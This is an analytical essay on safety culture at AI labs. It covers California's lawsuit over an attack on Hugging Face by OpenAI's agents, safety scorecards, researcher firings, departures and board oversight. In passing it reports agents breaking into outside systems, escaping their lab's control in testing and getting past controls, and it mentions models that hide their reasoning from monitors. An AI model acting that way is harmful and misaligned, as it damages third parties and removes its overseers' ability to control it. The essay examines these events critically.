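California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Ignoring signs would be much stronger evidence of a bad culture than missing them. No court has tested the allegations yet.

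The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but a lab that looked less carefully would have found fewer. In Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out for a challenge every major lab had identified. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also replayed the attack with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Such monitors might have given OpenAI time to act, though it is easier to catch an attack the lab has already studied.

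### What the outside scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company's framework on each criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

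The median company scored 18% overall. A company that matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the median company could close much of its gap to a full score by adopting commitments its competitors have already made.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which covers the example leaders set, employees' awareness of risk and whether people can speak up. Nvidia did best with 75%, while Anthropic and xAI each got 50%. Most did better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but it was often unclear who could veto the decision. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, but the group only advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions. All 12 scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings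 without interference.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and information from the companies, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. No company got an A in any category. The table combines the grades reported in 민 (2026), *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, with SaferAI's scores.

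| Lab | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk governance | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic first, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues found a similar disagreement with earlier rankings. They explained that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, while other assessors also credited published safety research and reports on individual models.

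xAI's 50% for risk culture illustrates the weakness of grading documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing such results. A lab with good habits and a thin document has the opposite problem. The Index covers more than frameworks, but it also depends on what companies disclose. xAI did not answer its survey, so its F may partly reflect silence.

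Documents also change, and SaferAI assessed the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Index reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This makes the promises more credible but also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

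An auditor inside the company could compare the documents with what people do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors read governance records, see how a lab allocates compute and interview staff. It sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors would see more private information and assess the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. Staff might also be guarded with an auditor their employer pays, a problem the paper tries to address with other ways of funding audits.

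Labs have started to give some outside evaluators access to their systems. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff from METR "employee-like access", though not to subjects such as model designs, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November, Inc. Russia reported another OpenAI pilot with four outside groups, in which OpenAI can still withhold material for security or to protect its intellectual property.

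### Can employees speak?

Employees' freedom to speak is the easiest sign of safety culture to test from outside. Journalists and courts can read a lab's contracts, and anyone can see whether employees who publicly criticize the lab keep their jobs.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his shares to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

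Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them. Until then, outsiders could learn almost nothing from former employees' silence, because they might have been satisfied or just not wanted to lose their shares.

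In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They accepted that labs could protect trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

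California wrote some of these protections into SB 53, a law covering the largest AI developers that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

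If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But these protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the lab who notices a danger has to rely on other laws. The protections also don't cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR.

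### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. All three had worried about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Balesni had argued that labs should agree not to build models that hide their written reasoning, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour.

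The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information published a story about the technique behind OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked to see the three researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who had helped METR with its investigation.

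OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in public, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), but it did not say what the breach was.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.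 OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired the three. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but he believes it was for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak, and even Anthropic's deal with METR excludes model designs. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he could say so, as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. But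 he lost his job about three weeks later, so although the post is good evidence of how free he felt when he wrote it, it is weak evidence of why OpenAI fired him.

An independent reviewer could compare the three with colleagues who had used Signal or spoken to outside groups but had not criticised the company. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if it had only warned those colleagues, while retaliation would be less likely if it had fired them too. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

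The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. The three wrote that sackings like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company, according to NDTV. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because employees who don't know which actions got the three dismissed can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak wants labs to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

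### Do methods from reactors and aircraft suit AI?

Engineers know a great deal about how reactors and aircraft fail, partly because they have investigated decades of accidents, but AI researchers have no comparable record for the systems they hope to build. Stelling and colleagues note that AI models can gain abilities unexpectedly and that some of the possible harms could be irreversible, so labs can't count on learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

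Kroll and colleagues think AI is less exceptional than many AI researchers believe. They argue that safety depends on how machines, people and incentives interact, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. So a model's good test results are not enough to show that the system around it is safe. They also see warning signs in the technology industry that are familiar from older disasters, including constant rush and a habit of not passing on bad news.

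An old mistake in estimating risk is to multiply the failure rates of separate parts as if their failures were unrelated. Suppose a lab has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 tests. If the failures are unrelated, all three should fail together once in a million tests. But if a shared weakness, such as a badly configured network, disables all three once in 1,000 tests, the real rate is about 1,000 times higher.

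Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they decline to consider dangers from hypothetical future systems. The labs are spending most of their research money on systems that don't exist yet, so someone has to think about what those systems might do.

Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that some methods will transfer more easily than others. Counting only the best commitment any company made on each criterion, the combined score was 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. A lab can give someone a veto, protect critics and record near misses without knowing what the next danger will be, but older industries can't give it a reliable estimate of how likely an unknown failure is. Those industries don't always follow their own methods, either. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in the 737 MAX before the aircraft's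 fatal crashes. Boeing did this partly by citing the good performance of a similar system in a military plane.

Many people at the labs would add that some hazards only become known through use, so a lab should release gradually stronger models, learn from their failures while the harm is still limited, and give society time to adapt. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a related argument for wide access, so that more people can help build defences. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

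The 2025 update that made ChatGPT too flattering supports the argument for gradual release, since users exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But gradual release works only if early failures are small, visible and similar to later ones. It also does little about accidents before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental models.

The comparison with cars is useful, but it leaves out the manufacturers. Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that American carmakers blamed drivers for crashes that better design could have made less deadly. The next year Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Learning through use made driving safer partly because people outside the companies could act on what they learned.

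## What do departures reveal about a lab's safety culture?

A researcher who resigns and publicly criticises how a lab handles risk usually gives up pay and influence, so the criticism deserves attention. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and those who write about leaving choose which reasons to give.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, vice-president for safety and policy, left around the same time, as did several researchers who had worked on GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Global News describes them as a breakaway group that promised a more safety-centred approach.

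OpenAI said at the time that it supported the move and expected the new project to do more research and less product development. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left because he objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or to selling AI. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. The fact that so many senior people left together is good evidence of a serious disagreement, but not of which side was right.

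### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that he gave up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise the company.

In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of the Superalignment team, announced their departures within hours of each other. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI had publicly tied its 20% compute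 pledge to the Superalignment team. It dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups, which it said would integrate safety work more deeply into its research.

A few days later, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced that she was leaving. She wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them, which Fortune (2024) interpreted as a reference to OpenAI's ethics, safety and governance teams. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He had begun to worry about OpenAI's culture before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, and the outcome convinced him that his concerns were justified. He also estimated that about 14 of some 30 people working on long-term risks had left.

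Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team. He said he wanted more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reports that he had worried when OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, but was reassured partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concerns. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, left within weeks. She wrote that after his exit and the end of the team, she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside.

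### The exits of 2026

OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team in February 2026. It had created the team in 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to keep its work in line with the aim of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation" (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Six or seven employees moved to other teams, and Achiam took a new post studying AI's effects on society. Panda counts the team as the second core safety unit OpenAI had disbanded, but it was the third if Brundage's team is included.

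Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left on 9 February. In his resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' integrity and kindness and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to there. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had described these pressures more fully in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them.

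In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". That is fair, though Sharma had explained why he couldn't give more detail. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether Anthropic had overruled a safety finding or whether Sharma was tired of difficult compromises.

In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations, resigned over the company's work with the Pentagon. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*, describes her as a senior leader, but she was not on a safety team, so a count of safety staff departures would leave her out.

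Several people with safety roles left OpenAI that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as OpenAI merged its safety work with research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) gives no reason from Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year.

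Achiam announced in July that he was leaving after almost nine years. He said he had no specific reason and had thought about it for a long time. Now that the whole world knew how powerful AI could become, he thought he could pursue the same mission outside a lab. The Chinese report *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (吕, 2026) nevertheless presents his exit as a typical case of safety staff leaving a company that has turned commercial. It adds that he lost the right to review products before launch when he changed roles in February. If so, that loss would matter more than his change of title. Achiam's statement doesn't support such a definite explanation for his departure.

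### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed account any of these people has published of trying to change a company before leaving it.

In January 2026, Turner began looking for ways to stop Google from selling cloud services to US immigration agencies. In February, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner feared that Google would accept a deal without such terms. He posted a warning in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 people reacted with hearts, and he contacted supporters privately. About 250 employees then signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous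 weapons.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight methods. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Demis Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner, nothing came of it, and Google signed a contract without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He then left and published his account in July.

Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding. Someone with access to the contract could settle much of this dispute. The dispute is over what Google allows customers to do with AI, so it is weaker evidence of how the company handles accidents or dangerous test results.

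### Jacob Coxon, David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

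Few people can compare the two labs from experience, though four months is a short time to judge one. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

David Robinson left OpenAI at the beginning of October, after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, but said he had never met a colleague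 at OpenAI with experience keeping either one safe.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was strengthening security in its test environments and working more with outside evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. But OpenAI paused training that summer after its agents had attacked Hugging Face or got past other controls, so the pauses are as consistent with Robinson's description of a company that responds to failures as they are with OpenAI's defence.

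Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, went on to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and left around the end of August. He did not publish his reasons until 26 November, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company attracts altruistic people. His complaint is that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then to compromise on safety when caution would make it lose the lead.

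Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to distrust its competitors, because its case for racing would be weaker if they turned out to be responsible. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. But he also credits the company with making sacrifices for safety, such as letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next flagship pre-training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Much of his conviction came from hundreds of conversations after he left, so the letter is not simply a record of why he resigned.

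### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice is also more effective when managers believe the person speaking might leave.

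Turner reasoned similarly. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people it could hardly replace might change its mind. He had little leverage himself, so he tried to persuade Dean to use his. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that Dean used his position to stop Google's own deal. In a shorter version of the essay, Turner argues that people who had signed the 2018 pledge could honestly explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit, but could not honestly stay silent. Dean left in August. Turner welcomed his departure but noted that no public information connects it with the Pentagon.

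Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. A lab that punishes nobody for speaking up may therefore still make it harder for staff to push for change, by giving them no time to do so.

Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when an organisation harms people outside it. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe is in as much danger after resigning as before. Hirschman argued that such people may find it harder to leave as things get worse, because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something worse. A lab could therefore keep its most frightened employees for years. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that concern among employees at AI companies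 increases with seniority. He says he stays because he hopes his research will make a disaster less likely.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A poor safety culture drives people out | Safety staff leave faster than similar colleagues, object to particular decisions and often continue the same work elsewhere | Equal exit rates across all teams |
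| People leave for better offers, because they are already rich or because they are burnt out | Exits from every kind of team, especially after shares vest or a hard launch | People who leave just before a large payment |
| People change their minds about AI risk | Exits from several labs at about the same time, including labs the leavers praise | Leavers who take a similar job at a rival |
| An open culture produces more public criticism | Critics who speak while still employed and keep their jobs | Critics who speak only after leaving |

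Leike's exit fits the first explanation well. He complained about OpenAI in particular and then did similar work at Anthropic, a competitor, so he hadn't turned against working on advanced AI. Anthropic was also an attractive employer, but a better offer alone wouldn't explain his public criticism of OpenAI.

Money is a poor explanation for why Kokotajlo and Coxon left. Kokotajlo gave up most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. But Coxon still had shares in OpenAI, and people who have already made money can more easily give up more. Wealth may therefore affect when some people feel able to leave, even if they want to leave because of safety concerns.

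Burnout also causes departures. In *Saying Goodbye*, an Anthropic employee who writes as mellogood described ending each week with less energy than the one before, but promised to keep supporting the company. Burnout still matters to safety culture, because a pace of work that exhausts people makes them more likely to miss a warning.

In 2026, critics left OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic within a few months of each other. Punto Informatico lists four more exits after Coxon's: Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels from DeepMind, and Joe Benton from Anthropic. If the culture at one lab were the only problem, the exits should have been concentrated there. In July, more than 1,300 employees across the leading labs also signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. This suggests that many people had become more worried about the technology itself. But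 OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into real companies' systems that year. Poor culture may partly explain such accidents, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

AI researchers' fear of extinction also dates back to at least 2022. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a survey from that year in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that loss of control over advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, now puts the risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He says self-improving AI is arriving faster than Anthropic had expected, so the biggest change may be how soon people expect the danger.

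Hubinger and Marks commented in support of Coxon while still working at Anthropic, which is fairly weak evidence for the open-culture explanation. Anthropic itself tells investors that AI could be catastrophic, and employees need little courage to agree with their employer. Hubinger went further when he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A harder test would be whether an employee who publicly opposed a particular launch still had a good career there two years later.

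The explanations also differ in how well they fit people who left DeepMind. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Fortune, 2026) cites four current and former employees who described delayed models, famous colleagues leaving and a bitter fight over defence contracts. One person may have cared about all three, so a resignation letter that gave only one reason would leave out the others.

### Six exits from 40 people, or from 400

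If six safety researchers left a lab in one year, the news coverage could be the same whether the lab had employed 40 safety researchers or 400. The lab would have lost 15% of them in the first case but only 1.5% in the second.

Even losing 15% of a safety team in a year may be ordinary. SignalFire's older retention figures imply that OpenAI lost about 18% of its staff a year, so a team that lost 15% would have slightly lower turnover than the company as a whole. Turnover on small teams also varies a lot by chance. If each of 40 people independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the team will lose between two and ten people in about 96% of years. A rise from three exits to eight would therefore be weak evidence that anything had changed.

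Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is far outside this range. Fourteen exits out of 30 is 47%, while the company's usual rate would have produced five or six in a full year. This makes 2024 the strongest case that safety staff left OpenAI unusually fast. However, the estimate comes from one critic, who counted from memory and had to decide who belonged to the group. Someone who already knows who left can easily define the group to include them. The Superalignment team alone had about 20 members some months before it ended, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, but nobody has published how many of them left the company.

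### What one resignation can prove

In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 50 have a poor safety culture and 50 have a good one. In any year, 30 of the labs with a poor culture and 15 of those with a good one have at least one protest resignation.

| | At least one protest resignation | None |
|---|---|---|
| 50 labs with a poor culture | 30 | 20 |
| 50 labs with a good culture | 15 | 35 |

Of the 45 labs with a protest resignation, 30 have a poor culture. An outsider who started with even odds should therefore raise the probability of a poor culture to 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the lab's culture is good. A year without a protest resignation lowers the probability to 36%, because 20 of the 55 labs without one have a poor culture.

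Now suppose the labs with poor cultures silence half of their critics, so that only 30% of these labs have a public protest. A protest is then equally likely at either kind of lab, and the outsider learns nothing from it. If the poor labs silence more critics, so that only 15% have a protest, a protest becomes evidence of a good culture because critics are freer to speak at good labs. The probability that a lab with a protest has a poor culture falls to 33%. The non-disparagement terms that OpenAI used until May 2024 could have hidden criticism in this way.

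How much a protest resignation reveals also depends on the size of the lab. Suppose each safety researcher has a 2% yearly chance of resigning in protest under a good culture and 4% under a poor one. With 40 researchers, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is about 55% at the good lab and 80% at the poor one. With 400, it is over 99% at both. So at a big lab, outsiders learn almost nothing from hearing that somebody resigned in protest. They need to know how many people did, which on average would be eight at the good lab and 16 at the poor one.

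Several protests are stronger evidence than one, but only if people decide separately. In the 100 labs, a second independent protest at the same lab would raise the 67% to 80%. Axios reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Researchers who left afterwards had an example to follow, a ready audience, and journalists looking for similar stories. The number of public resignations after September 2026 is therefore not comparable with the number before.

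The real probabilities are unknown, and a departing employee's statements can be more informative than the departure itself. Robinson's claim that he met nobody at OpenAI with a background in aviation or nuclear safety is specific, and OpenAI could answer it by naming hires with that background. Sharma's remark about pressure on values is less informative because it could be true of almost any employer.

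### What departures do to the lab

Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave. Nigeria's railways kept running badly partly because their most demanding customers switched to trucks and stopped complaining. Similarly, if the members of a safety team who are most willing to object to a launch resign, the next review may draw fewer objections, and managers may mistake this for agreement.

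The exits at OpenAI in 2024 show how one departure can encourage another. Brundage had once taken comfort from colleagues who shared his concerns, and Campbell left partly because Brundage had left. New staff can fill their positions but may not know which exceptions the lab made at earlier launches. Robinson had overseen 12 safety reports, so he could have noticed if a test result that worried people at the third launch seemed normal to them by the twelfth.

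The authority a lab gave to a departing employee also disappears unless the lab gives it to someone else. A new head of safety who reports to the head of research may have less power to say no than someone who reported to the chief executive. OpenAI argues for putting safety staff inside research teams on the grounds that they can influence a model while its developers are still designing it. This is a good argument for working more closely, but the safety staff then depend for their budgets and promotions on managers who want the model finished. Outsiders would need to know who could say no before and after each reorganisation.

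Departures can help safety elsewhere. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he took with him what he knew about supervising advanced models. VKTR's *A World in Peril* reports that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, from Anthropic to OpenAI. If a safety method works at both labs, two companies become safer. The benefit is smaller if the lab that lost the researcher stops doing the work, or if the method mainly helps the new employer release a stronger model sooner.

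Other former employees try to influence the whole industry from outside. Brundage became lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent audits of labs. Coxon's resignation brought AI risk to the attention of far more people than an internal memo could have. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged in the days after his post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei made his call within a week of Coxon's resignation, but the labs had already paused some training by then, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon caused Amodei's call.

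### The missing figures

No large lab publishes how many people leave its safety teams each year, or how that compares with departures among other technical staff of similar seniority. Zeki's and SignalFire's figures don't distinguish safety staff from other employees. They are consistent with Zarkesh's statement that not many people leave Anthropic, but they don't show whether its safety researchers stay as long as everyone else.

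Even a published exit rate could mislead if it left out transfers. Suppose a safety team starts the year with 40 people. Six resign, and the lab dismisses two and moves 20 to product teams. The resignation rate is 15%, but only 12 of the original 40 remain on the team. OpenAI's mission alignment team ceased to exist in February 2026, though nobody on it had to leave the company.

A useful record of departures would give the number of safety staff at the start of each year and that year's hires, transfers, resignations and dismissals, with the same figures for other researchers. It would also show how many of the people who left had filed a safety objection in their last year, and how many left soon after their shares vested. If people who objected were twice as likely to leave as similar colleagues who had not objected, that would be much better evidence about culture than public letters.

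Labs could reasonably object that figures for a team of six would reveal private facts about individuals. They could instead publish totals for all safety staff and show the details to an auditor in confidence. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa, writing in The Indian Express about Coxon, argue that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be wrong. At present the public mostly does depend on them, and it hears from the few who can afford to leave, are legally free to talk and want to speak publicly.

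## Who can hold a lab to its mission under competition?

An employee who thinks a lab is abandoning its mission can complain or leave, but stopping a launch takes someone with authority over the people who want it. Directors, trustees, controlling shareholders and governments can have that authority. Written policies and staff who are hard to replace can also restrain managers without having authority over them. The strength of each check depends on how well it is protected from the people it is supposed to restrain.

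### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote in choosing directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, got almost no notice. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it.

By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman a job and was ready to take his colleagues too. Investors lobbied for his return, and his dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of those four directors left the board.

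The directors had the legal right to hold out. They would then have controlled a famous company with about 25 employees who hadn't signed.

The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 was a poor test of a safety veto. Fortune (2026) says the board acted "reportedly in part over safety concerns". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A law firm hired after the crisis concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI published no full report. During the crisis, the staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who told them almost nothing. They might have divided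 more evenly if the board had published a finding that a particular model was dangerous.

Some lawyers think the arrangement was a mistake from the start. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a law paper from May 2026, compares it with the one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then sold nearly $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territory. The paper concludes that guardians who can override investors may harm those investors and achieve the opposite of the mission.

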